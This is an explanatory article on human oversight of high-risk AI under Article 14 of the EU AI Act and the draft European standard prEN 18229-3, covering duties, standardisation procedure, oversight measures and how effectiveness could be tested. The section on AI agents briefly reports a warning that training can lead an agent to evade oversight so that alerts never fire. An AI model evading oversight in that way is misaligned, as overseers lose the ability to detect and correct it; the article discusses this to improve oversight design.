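# Human oversight of high-risk AI in European harmonised standards

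## What the AI Act requires and what a harmonised standard does

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024) requires human oversight, meaning that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The Act bans a handful of AI practices, puts light duties or none on most systems, and applies its strictest product rules to high-risk systems, which are those that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Some of these systems belong to products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already cover. Others are used in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit, education, policing and border control.

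The Act divides the work between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital, employer or police force, uses the system in its own work. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to oversee the system.

The five paragraphs of Article 14 do not specify how good oversight has to be to count as effective. EU product law usually leaves such detail to technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN, are drafting prEN 18229-3, "AI trustworthiness framework - Part 3: Human oversight" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). If the European Commission accepts the finished text, a provider that follows it will be legally presumed to have a system that meets the requirements the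 standard covers. The drafting committee therefore has to decide what terms the legislators left open mean in practice, and some of those choices require it to weigh people's interests against each other.

Adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission took that position in its 2026 draft guidelines on classification, according to the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The class stays the same because a person's involvement does not change the system's purpose or the field it serves. High-risk systems need human oversight in any case.

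### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

If a software firm sells an employer a system for ranking job applicants, and the employer's recruiter uses the ranking, the firm is the provider, the employer is the deployer and the recruiter is the overseer.

Article 14(1) obliges the firm to design and develop the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Because the duty is to make oversight possible, a ranking system that no recruiter ever looks at could still satisfy it if a recruiter could have overseen the system effectively.

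Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These risks can come from a system's intended use or from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an employer treating an advisory ranking as the final decision. The aim applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot offer oversight as a substitute for an accurate system. Article 14 does not specify how much risk may remain once a person is overseeing the system.

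Article 14(3) requires the measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, or identify one that is suitable for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the example, the firm might design the system to hide the ranking until the recruiter has opened the application, or it might include an instruction that the recruiter read a sample of rejected applications every week. In both cases the provider identifies the measure before the system reaches the market.

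Article 14(4) is the most concrete part. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation so that they detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely, or rely too much, on a machine's output;
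- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation or stop it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Points (a) to (c) concern what the overseer knows, and points (d) and (e) concern what the overseer can do. An engineer can check points (d) and (e) fairly easily, for example by testing whether the recruiter can move a candidate back up the list. It is harder to check that she "properly" understands the system's limits. Point (b) is odder still, because it requires only that she can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, whether or not that awareness changes how she behaves. For remote biometric identification, paragraph 5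 also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### The provider's duty and the deployer's duty

Nothing in Article 14(4) makes the employer pick a suitable recruiter. That duty stands in Article 26(2), which obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Article 26(1) adds that deployers must take measures to use the system according to its instructions. Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own staff and activities when they implement the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. (The Act also has a general duty on AI literacy in Article 4, separate from this one, which the legislators loosened in 2026.)

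Article 13 requires the provider to write instructions for use that describe the oversight measures, including any technical help with interpreting outputs. Through these instructions, the provider tells the employer what oversight the product is designed for, and the employer supplies the person to carry it out and the working conditions.

Dividing the work this way makes sense. The firm controls the interface and knows the error rates, but it doesn't control how many applications a recruiter handles in an afternoon or whether her manager discourages overrides. The employer controls the workload and the management but usually cannot change the software. The division still leaves a gap. A firm might ship a working override function with clear instructions, and the employer might assign a trained recruiter with formal authority to use it, but give her so many files that she approves nearly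 every ranking without reading it. The firm would have a good case that it met Article 14. The employer would point to the training record and the job description, though a regulator could reply that she lacked the "necessary support". Neither article obliges anyone to test this interface with this person under this workload, and only such a test can show whether oversight prevents harm.

One organisation can be both provider and deployer. For example, a public authority that builds its own fraud-detection model and puts it into service has the duties of both roles and can see the oversight problem from both sides.

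### How a standard comes to have legal effect

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission to the European standards organisations, which may decline it. The current request for AI is the *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), reference C(2025) 3871.

Drafting then goes to a technical committee, here the joint committee JTC 21 of CEN and CENELEC. Its working group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, is responsible for the oversight draft. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the controlled vocabulary that drafters use. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The choice of verb matters because documents that contain only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, according to *Harmonised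 Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. This is one reason Europe is writing its own text even though an international committee already has one, ISO/IEC 42105, "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems".

Every harmonised standard also has an annex, informally called Annex Z, that maps its clauses to articles of the law. The Commission requires this mapping to distinguish the clauses necessary for legal compliance from the rest, and to list any legal requirement the standard does not cover. According to Bisconti and Galisai, independent consultants appointed by the Commission review the mapping. They call it "a contract with the presumption of conformity" and argue that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and invites litigation. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the oversight draft's annex,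 Annex ZA, in the table of contents.

Once a standard is drafted, it goes to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies gather comments and vote. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a Substack post on an earlier JTC 21 draft, countries have 12 weeks to vote, and 17 partner and liaison organisations can also comment. The committee then normally works through the comments and puts a revised text to a formal vote.

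A positive vote still has no effect under the AI Act. The Commission first assesses whether the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover, and then publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Following the standard brings the presumption of conformity only after publication, and only for the requirements the standard covers. A provider may ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way. One that follows it remains bound by the law itself, but as Bisconti and Galisai put it, the evidentiary burden shifts, because the provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own approach. The standard matters more for biometric systems, because Article 43 lets a provider that has applied harmonised standards assess itself where it would otherwise need an outside body.

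The Commission's request limits the presumption of conformity to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include Article 14 on human oversight but not Article 26 on deployers' obligations. According to the scope statement given by DIN, prEN 18229-3 is likewise "primarily intended for organizations placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", meaning providers. The draft contains clauses on measures that deployers carry out, but an employer that buys a conforming product does not gain a presumption that its recruiter is competent.

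EN 18286, on providers' quality management systems, is the only standard to have completed the procedure under the AI Act so far. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 and failed. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) distributes for JTC 21, reported that the draft missed the thresholds for both the number of countries in favour and their share of population, and drew 1,288 comments. The committee set aside five days in March to go through disputed comments. The standard had been published by July, according to the Luxembourg data sheet in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). By the end of November the Commission had published its reference, the first for any AI Act standard, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Complying with the standard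 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, but not with Article 14, on human oversight.

### What the Commission requested on oversight

The Commission adopted the request on 23 June 2025 and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days later. The request replaced one from May 2023 that covered the same ten subjects, with human oversight as the fifth. The Commission set a new date because CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024, and it aligned the wording with the final text of the Act, which had been adopted after the first request. The committee had already been at work for two years, so the short deadline was less unreasonable than it looks. The deadline still passed without an oversight standard, and the text that went out for enquiry appeared almost a year late.

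Much of what the Commission requires applies to all ten subjects. Standards must contain technical specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance. Their definitions must not contradict the Act's, and where the two differ, the Act's prevails. They must reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and distinguishes from research still at an experimental stage. This distinction may well matter for human oversight, where much of the knowledge about how people work with machine advice comes from experiments. The requirement that bears most directly on oversight is that standards must include, "where applicable", methods for verification, validation and testing, "objectively verifiable criteria", and implementable methods to assess compliance.

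An objectively verifiable criterion is one that two assessors, working separately, would judge the same way. Such a criterion is easy to write for a stop button but hard to write for the recruiter's understanding. The words "where applicable" allow drafters to say that no objective criterion exists for a given ability and to require only a documented process.

Section 2.5 of Annex II, the clause on human oversight, is two sentences long. It requires the standards to set up specifications for human oversight that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 14". The next clause, on accuracy, is far more demanding. It defines the term, requires providers to select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics, and calls, where justified, for tools and metrics specific to certain systems. Earlier in the annex, the Commission states that sections 2.5 and 2.6 lay down requirements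 for sector-specific rules on oversight and accuracy, but only section 2.6 contains anything of the kind. The statement may be left over from the earlier request. Either way, the committee got no instruction on whether oversight in a hospital should differ from oversight in a bank.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, wanted more than the request requires. In a brief written shortly after the Act's adoption, it accepts that no standard can prescribe oversight measures for every system. It expects clear requirements on how a provider selects, implements and tests the measures, with verifiable outcomes and criteria for testing how well the measures prevent and minimise risk, "involving natural persons as required". The brief is not binding. The request sets the terms but does not address such effectiveness tests, so JTC 21 was largely free to decide how far the draft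 would go towards requiring them.

Bisconti and Galisai would expect the committee not to set thresholds, and want sector profiles to set them instead. They argue that a standard for all sectors can require oversight capabilities, documentation and methods of testing, but cannot sensibly fix a tolerable error rate, because a miss rate that is fine in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. This is persuasive as far as it goes, but a provider could follow the general standard and benefit from the presumption of conformity before anyone has written the profile for its sector.

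### The draft's history and the calendar

In February 2026, Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework still covered human oversight together with logging and transparency, ETUC reported, and the working group had just sent its final version to the Commission ahead of the enquiry. That version did not go to enquiry. On 11 March the Serbian standards body registered a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, as ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. By May, Part 1 covered only logging, the subject of the enquiry draft in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). On 29 May DIN opened its project on a Part 3 that covered only human oversight. By July, transparency had become Part 2.

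There is little public explanation for the split. One clear advantage is that a dispute over oversight can no longer delay the logging standard. The disadvantage is that an overseer's abilities under Article 14(4) depend on what the system records and explains, and those matters are now covered in separate documents with separate votes.

The British draft for comment came out on 30 July 2026, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The German draft followed on 7 August, priced from 105.20 euros, and DIN took comments until 7 October. No result of the enquiry seems to have been published by early December. The price is notable because the Commission's own request cites a March 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards. Members of the public who wanted to comment on human oversight had to buy the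 text or know someone on a committee.

The result of the enquiry vote matters more than usual. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed on exceptional measures to make the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They had a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, which their announcement does not name. They also decided that a draft with a positive enquiry skips the formal vote, and that comments from the enquiry wait for the next version of the standard. They call this temporary and stress that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. If countries approved prEN 18229-3, an objection from a trade union or a hospital association to the way it defines a term would wait for the second edition, and the first would go to the Commission uncorrected. A negative vote would force a revision now and delay the standard.

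The time needed can be estimated from EN 18286, which was referenced in the Official Journal at most about ten months after its failed enquiry closed. The same interval from 7 October 2026 would put the oversight standard's reference in August 2027. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so in that case the Commission would presumably have to extend or replace it, as it did in 2025.

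The high-risk rules were originally due to start applying in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products under Annex I. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking their start to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union instead set fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. These dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include both the provider's duty in Article 14 and the deployer's in Article 26. In the recitals, the legislators attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Legal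 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says companies should not count on another extension if the standards are late again.

On the ten-month estimate, a provider of a recruitment system would have the final standard about four months before it had to comply, which is little time to redesign an interface. If the standard came later, Article 14 would still apply, and each provider would have to work out what effective oversight means and persuade a regulator that it was right. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which could help with both halves of the problem.

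A system already on the market before the date the rules apply to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The legislators removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, and until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. For other products under Annex I, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit individual requirements, including Article 14, where the sector's own law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

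## Kinds of oversight measure in the draft standard

DIN's published table of contents for prEN 18229-3 shows how the drafters divided the subject, but not what a provider has to do under each heading. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page for reading and commenting on the draft, gives the scope as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", so the text mixes binding clauses with advice.

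Clause 5 makes up most of the document. It begins with risk management (5.2), then names three categories of oversight measure, which concern when a person looks at the system (5.3). It goes on to cover the measures a deployer carries out (5.4) and later sets out four functions for intervening, which concern what the person overseeing the system can do after looking at it (5.7). The clause also covers automation bias, training material and biometrics.

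### In the loop and on the loop

Most writing on oversight uses an older vocabulary. The EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines, as summarised in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, distinguish three models. A human in the loop takes an active part in the process the system serves. A human on the loop only monitors the system as it works. A human in command supervises at a high level and decides when and how to use the system.

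In the recruitment example, the recruiter is in the loop if she must approve each rejection before the applicant receives it. She is on the loop if the tool sends the rejections itself while she watches. The head of personnel is in command if he decides that the tool may rank applicants for warehouse jobs but not for management posts.

Not everyone uses these terms in the same way. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, uses "on the loop" to mean that the system acts fully automatically and a person can reverse the action later. A provider that promises "human-on-the-loop oversight" could therefore mean that someone monitors the system as it runs or that someone reviews its actions afterwards. The draft's titles avoid this ambiguity by naming the kind of measure directly, although clause 3.4, on oversight terms, may still define the older labels.

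The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The head of personnel in the example does none of these things from day to day, so being in command would not count as oversight under this definition.

### Three categories of measure

Retrospective review, in the ordinary sense, means that a person examines outputs after the system has produced them. The recruiter might read 20 rejected applications every Friday. Reviews take little time, and they can reveal patterns that are not visible in single cases, such as a tool that rejects most people with a career break. However, an output may already have caused harm by the time someone reviews it.

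With alert-triggered intervention, the recruiter does other work until the software notifies her, for example because it could not find any work history in a CV. This takes less of her attention, but it only catches problems that somebody foresaw and wrote a rule for.

In continuous monitoring, the overseer keeps the incoming scores in view and can step in at any time. She might notice something nobody foresaw. But continuous monitoring is expensive, and people are bad at it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar.

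None of the three titles plainly describes a person approving each output before it takes effect, which is what "in the loop" usually means. The only title that does is in the part on biometrics, "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". The committee may regard approval as a form of review, since a recruiter who signs off a rejection is looking at an output that already exists.

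### Four ways to intervene

The draft's four intervention functions are disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. They follow points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), which also let the overseer choose not to use the system. The draft does not give that option its own title.

Disregarding an output means deciding without it. For example, the recruiter closes the ranking and reads the applications in the order they arrived. The software hardly needs a feature for this, but the process around it may need to allow for it. If the tool sends rejections automatically, ignoring the ranking does not help the applicant in 80th place.

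Overriding means replacing the output with one's own decision. The recruiter moves that applicant up to fifth place, and the tool has to keep him there when it next recalculates. An override that the next recalculation undoes would still appear to work in a demonstration.

Reversing means undoing an effect the output has already had. If the rejection has gone out, the recruiter can withdraw it, reopen the application and invite the applicant to an interview. This works only while the earlier situation can be restored, so the recruiter can no longer reverse the effect once another candidate has signed the contract.

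A safe state is a condition in which the system does no further harm. For the ranking tool, this could mean that it stops scoring and sending emails, keeps every application and lists the ones it has not processed. Simply switching it off might leave applications unread past the deadline. A safe state is harder to define for an insulin pump, because the patient may need the next dose. The provider has to define the safe state for each product, and it may change from one moment to the next.

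The timing of oversight limits which functions are useful. A recruiter who reviews the rankings each Friday can do little except reverse decisions, because the emails have already gone out. To disregard or override a ranking, she has to review it before the tool acts on it.

### The reaction timeframe

Clause 5.2 starts with identifying risk scenarios. For the ranking tool, one scenario is that after an update it can no longer read a certain file format, so it scores applicants who used that format at zero and rejects them. A separate draft on risk management, prEN 18228, covers the general method for finding risks. According to ETUC, the drafters finished it in December 2025. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis that drew on working drafts from January 2026, reports that prEN 18228 requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness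 when they identify its risk-related characteristics.

The next title is "Reaction timeframe". The underlying idea fits in one line. A person can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm occurs.

The figures in this example are invented. The tool rejects 500 applicants a week, and the fault affects 25 of them. It emails each rejection four hours after scoring, and the employer fills the job ten days after scoring. The recruiter needs 30 minutes to understand the problem and 10 minutes to stop or withdraw the rejection. If she reviews rejections every Friday, the fault can go unnoticed for up to seven days. If the tool sends an alert, she sees it within an hour during working time. If she watches the scores live, she notices the fault within about five minutes.

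| Measure | Longest time to notice | Total reaction time | Before the email (4 hours)? | Before the job is gone (10 days)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly review | 7 days | 7 days 40 min | No | Yes, if she reads an affected file |
| Alert | 1 hour | 1 h 40 min | Yes, in working hours | Yes |
| Live monitoring | 5 min | 45 min | Yes, in working hours | Yes |

If the aim is to stop the email, the four-hour limit rules out retrospective review. Daily reviews would not be reliable either, since a fault could go unnoticed for up to 24 hours. An alert leaves 2 hours and 20 minutes to spare, but only while the recruiter is at work. If the tool scores a CV at 5 p.m. on Friday, the email goes out at 9 p.m. and she sees the alert on Monday morning. The provider could solve this by holding all rejections until the next working afternoon, which would give the recruiter more time and probably be cheaper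 than a night shift.

If the aim is to save the applicant's chance at the job, the limit is ten days, so a weekly review is quick enough. But the recruiter reads only a sample of the rejections. If she picks 20 of the 500 at random, she has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 25 affected applicants. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 55. In the worst case, only one Friday review takes place before the job is filled.

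So the result depends on what counts as the harm. An engineer can measure how long each step takes, but it is a value judgement whether a wrong rejection is a harm worth preventing even if the employer later withdraws it.

The next title is "Selection and documentation of measures". If a provider recorded these times for every scenario, an assessor could check them. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) notes that Annex IV of the Act already requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures. It is unclear from the title whether the draft requires the times themselves or only the provider's conclusion.

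### Overload and competing tasks

The calculation above assumes one problem at a time. Clause 5.2.5, "Overload and conflict", concerns what happens when several arrive together. Suppose five alerts with different causes arrive at once, the recruiter first looks after an hour, and each alert takes her 40 minutes. She finishes the fourth after 220 minutes, just inside the four-hour limit, but the measure fails for the fifth, which she finishes after 260 minutes, when the email has already gone out.

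"Conflict" could mean that the overseer also has interviews to hold that afternoon, or that two overseers disagree about a candidate. In either case, much of the solution is up to the employer. The EDPS paper advises organisations to give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time for review". A provider cannot write the employer's rota, but it can work out how many alerts one person can handle and put that number in the instructions for use.

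Clause 5.2.6 covers the review of oversight assignments. A provider or employer would have good reason to review them if the number of applications doubled, since the number of alerts would roughly double too.

### Measures left to the deployer

Clause 5.4 of the draft covers measures that the provider identifies but the deployer carries out. It has separate titles on the conditions for using these measures, "Limitations on residual risk" and notifications that the deployer implements.

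Residual risk is what remains after the provider has taken its own measures. If the unreadable file format is expensive to fix, the provider may be tempted to write in the manual that a recruiter must check every rejection, and then treat the risk as dealt with. Checking 500 rejections a week at five minutes each would take almost 42 hours, a full-time job that the employer may never fill. A standard could limit this by capping the risk a provider may leave to its customers, or by forbidding it to rely on their staff as the only safeguard. The title is compatible with either approach.

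Notifications have the same problem to a lesser degree. If the employer routes the tool's alerts to a shared mailbox that nobody reads in the afternoon, the time to notice an alert grows from one hour to most of a day. The provider can't control the mailbox, but it can state how quickly somebody has to see an alert for the measure to work.

### When no person can react in time

Some harms happen too fast for a person to intervene. Nannini and colleagues list a first screening interview by chat among the uses of AI in recruitment. If the system asks an applicant whether she is pregnant, the harm occurs when she reads the question, before a recruiter can step in. Clause 5.2.4 is titled "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".

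Article 14 does not exempt fast systems. The phrase "when technically feasible" appears only in paragraph 3, where it qualifies the measures that a provider builds into the system. The basic duty to design a system that people can effectively oversee has no such condition. The abilities in paragraph 4 apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives a provider some choice in how a person intervenes but can hardly be read as permission to drop oversight.

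The scope of real-time oversight depends on what "infeasible" means. A recruiter could approve every question in a chat before the applicant sees it, but the long pauses would make the product less attractive. When a system has to disconnect a faulty power line within a fraction of a second, however, waiting for a person would itself cause harm. If the standard treats real-time oversight as infeasible in both cases, a provider could avoid it by making its product faster.

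Where nobody can step in, oversight is only possible before or after the event. Under a recital of the Act, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider of the chat system could block questions about pregnancy with separate code that the AI model cannot change. Afterwards, the recruiter could read transcripts, delete answers the employer should never have had and offer a new interview.

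### Systems that act in many steps

AI agents make this problem more general. An agent plans its own steps, uses outside tools such as email or a calendar, and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement. Neither the Act nor the drafts define the term, as Nannini and colleagues note, but the rules still apply to agents. An agent that ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails is a high-risk system because it is used in recruitment.

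No title in the oversight draft mentions agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard on Article 14 will have to address the gap in oversight that arises when a system takes many steps on its own. They cite a report by the policy organisation The Future Society, which predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They warn that training can lead an agent to evade oversight, in which case a well-designed alert might never fire.

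*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the problem lies in Article 14(4) itself, because the abilities it lists assume that an overseer can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. The paper calls these assumptions naive. The objection is strongest for reversal. A recruiter can usually stop an agent's program, but if it has already sent 40 rejections and booked 12 interviews, stopping it does not undo them. Someone has to decide which to reverse, and finding them may take longer than the agent took to carry them out. The objection is weaker against the Article as a whole, because "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves some room to adapt the abilities to the system.

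There may also be no single place to intervene. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one actor rarely builds or operates an entire agentic system, which makes responsibility for oversight hard to assign. The recruitment agent might run on one company's model, use another's calendar service and send its emails through a third. The employer's stop button might halt the model but not the messages already waiting in the email service.

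#### Oversight exercised in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer do part of the work before the agent starts. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles her professional correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well not have an agent. If she only checks overall patterns, she misses what matters to her. The agent may have a good reason for every meeting it declines and still, over a week, turn away mostly students, because their requests tend to come at short notice. No single refusal is wrong, so there is no single moment at which to step in. The reaction-time calculation has the same problem, since the harm builds up gradually and it is unclear when the clock should start.

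Their answer is a "normative agenda", a written set of conditions that the agent works under. It contains the purposes of the task, limits on what the agent may do, considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and triggers for handing a case back to a person. The overseer writes the agenda, inspects what the agent did under it, and revises it for the next round. In the recruitment example, the agenda might allow the agent to book interviews but not to reject anyone with a relevant qualification, and it might tell the agent to hand over any application that mentions a disability.

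The idea comes partly from research on how people supervise automated machinery. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues argue that the more a machine does on its own, the less its supervisor can monitor it without losing the benefit of its autonomy. The supervisor should therefore spend more effort on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterwards. A manager who delegates to an employee does much the same, but she can ask whether the employee understands why something matters and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. She cannot rely on that with an agent, so she has to write down her reasons.

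The paper presents this as a complement to oversight during operation, and as arguably in line with Article 14. The recital on in-built constraints supports that reading by describing limits set in advance, as does Article 14(3) by accepting measures that the provider builds in before the sale. But Article 14(4) still requires that the overseer can set aside an output "in any particular situation" and can stop the system, so an agenda could not replace those functions. In the draft's terms, the triggers resemble alert-triggered intervention and the inspection resembles retrospective review, but the agenda itself has no obvious place.

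The paper's account is philosophical and includes no experiment showing that people can write good agendas or that agents keep to them. The paper also discusses the risk that an agenda gives its writer an illusion of control. However, the account provides a useful test, because it holds that an agent follows a reason only if it would behave differently were the reason different. An assessor could therefore change one rule in the agenda, run the agent on the same cases and see whether its behaviour changes. This comes close to the verifiable criteria the Commission asked for, although it would not show whether the rule was a good one.

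### ISO/IEC 42105 and the Spanish guideline

DIN took comments on the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, the international guidance on human oversight, until 16 February 2026, according to its *Information technology* (2025). ISO may have published the final version since. One German committee on trustworthiness follows both this text and prEN 18229-3, so some experts have probably commented on both. ISO/IEC 42105 cannot support a presumption of conformity, but a provider could cite it as evidence of accepted good practice.

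AESIA's guideline is free to read but not binding. The agency developed it through Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, in which companies work through the Act's requirements with the authorities, and last revised it on 10 December 2025. The guideline refers to the oversight standard by its old title, which dates from when Part 1 still covered oversight.

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even where the system takes many actions. It gives two examples. In one, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and an official validates each amount. In the other, a smart insulin pump proposes each dose, and a doctor validates or adjusts it before the patient takes it. AESIA advises against relying on after-the-fact control for high-risk systems, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse.

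But each output must also be approved in time. If the doctor is busy, the patient waits, and a late dose can do harm too. AESIA accepts that there are often too many actions for a person to intervene in each one, but it does not explain how to keep approval meaningful when the volume is high. On the figures above, the recruiter would need her whole week to spend five minutes reading each rejection.

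Whichever model applies, AESIA wants a mechanism to deactivate the system immediately and a continuity plan so that the work it supported can carry on. It also wants the system to record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. This modest requirement is very useful because it lets anyone calculate the override rate, the share of outputs that the overseer rejects or changes.

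AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In the pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it in testing and training. AESIA restricts it to test environments, since a deliberate error in live use could reach a real patient. The closest title in the draft standard is "Testing for automation bias".

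The guideline and the Act fit together less well on who chooses the system's level of autonomy. AESIA leaves this choice to the deployer, while the provider supplies the technical means for each level. Under Article 14(3), however, the provider has to identify the oversight measures before the product reaches the market. If an employer switches the ranking tool from approval of each rejection to a weekly review, the provider's calculation of reaction times is no longer valid. The provider can prevent this by stating in the instructions which levels of autonomy it has assessed, because Article 26(1) then requires the employer to keep to them.

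## Effective oversight and how it could be tested

An AI system can still harm the people it assesses even when the alerts, reviews and stop button its provider built in all work as designed. Whether that oversight counts as effective depends on what "effective" means, which the AI Act does not define.

### Two readings of "effective"

Oversight could be judged effective if the overseer is able to intervene, or only if it reduces harm. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* (Andrews) reports the first as a minimum, citing Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, who describes oversight at its most basic as a person's ability to intervene or overrule an algorithm's decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a week-long research seminar, judges effectiveness by how far oversight lowers the likelihood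 and severity of harm.

Article 14 supports both readings. Paragraphs 1 and 4 concern what people *can* do, whereas the aim of reducing risk in paragraph 2 suggests that results matter, though oversight can have that aim without achieving it.

Suppose an update makes the ranking tool score applicants with a career break far too low. The stop button halts the tool within seconds, the override function works, and the recruiter knows how to use both. But nothing on her screen shows the fault, and each rejection looks plausible by itself. Over six months the tool wrongly rejects 300 people, and she never presses the button. Her oversight was effective on the ability reading, since she could have stopped the tool at any time, but not on the results reading, since the same 300 people would have been rejected if nobody had been overseeing it.

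A defender of the ability reading could reply that the recruiter was never able to intervene, since nobody can stop an error they can't see. Article 14(4)(a) supports this reply because it requires that overseers can detect anomalies. But if ability includes noticing errors, an assessor can't establish it by pressing the stop button. The assessor has to find out what the recruiter does when the tool goes wrong, which is a question about results.

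If oversight is judged literally by its results, even an excellent overseer is ineffective in a year when the tool makes no mistakes, because she has nothing to prevent. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) avoids this problem by defining effective oversight as oversight that "reliably reduces the risks" of using a system. The word "reliably" makes effectiveness depend on what the overseer would do across the errors the system might make, which a tester can check by planting errors. The provider also has to guarantee only that suitable people, working under stated conditions, catch enough of what goes wrong, not what happens at each customer's office.

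Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, she corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone well enough that person and system together do better than either alone. The recruiter with the working stop button could manage a handover if the tool crashed, but she fails at error detection.

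### Four conditions for the overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions that make it easier to see why she fails. On its account, the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and to do that a person needs causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

**Causal power** means that the overseer can change what the system does or the effects of what it does. How much she needs depends on the product. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that recommends university applicants, it might be enough to let the overseer overwrite recommendations and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options" that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or the option to make decisions that the workplace ignores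 by default. A provider would therefore have to show that each control changes the outcome in the finished product and stays available long enough for a person to use it.

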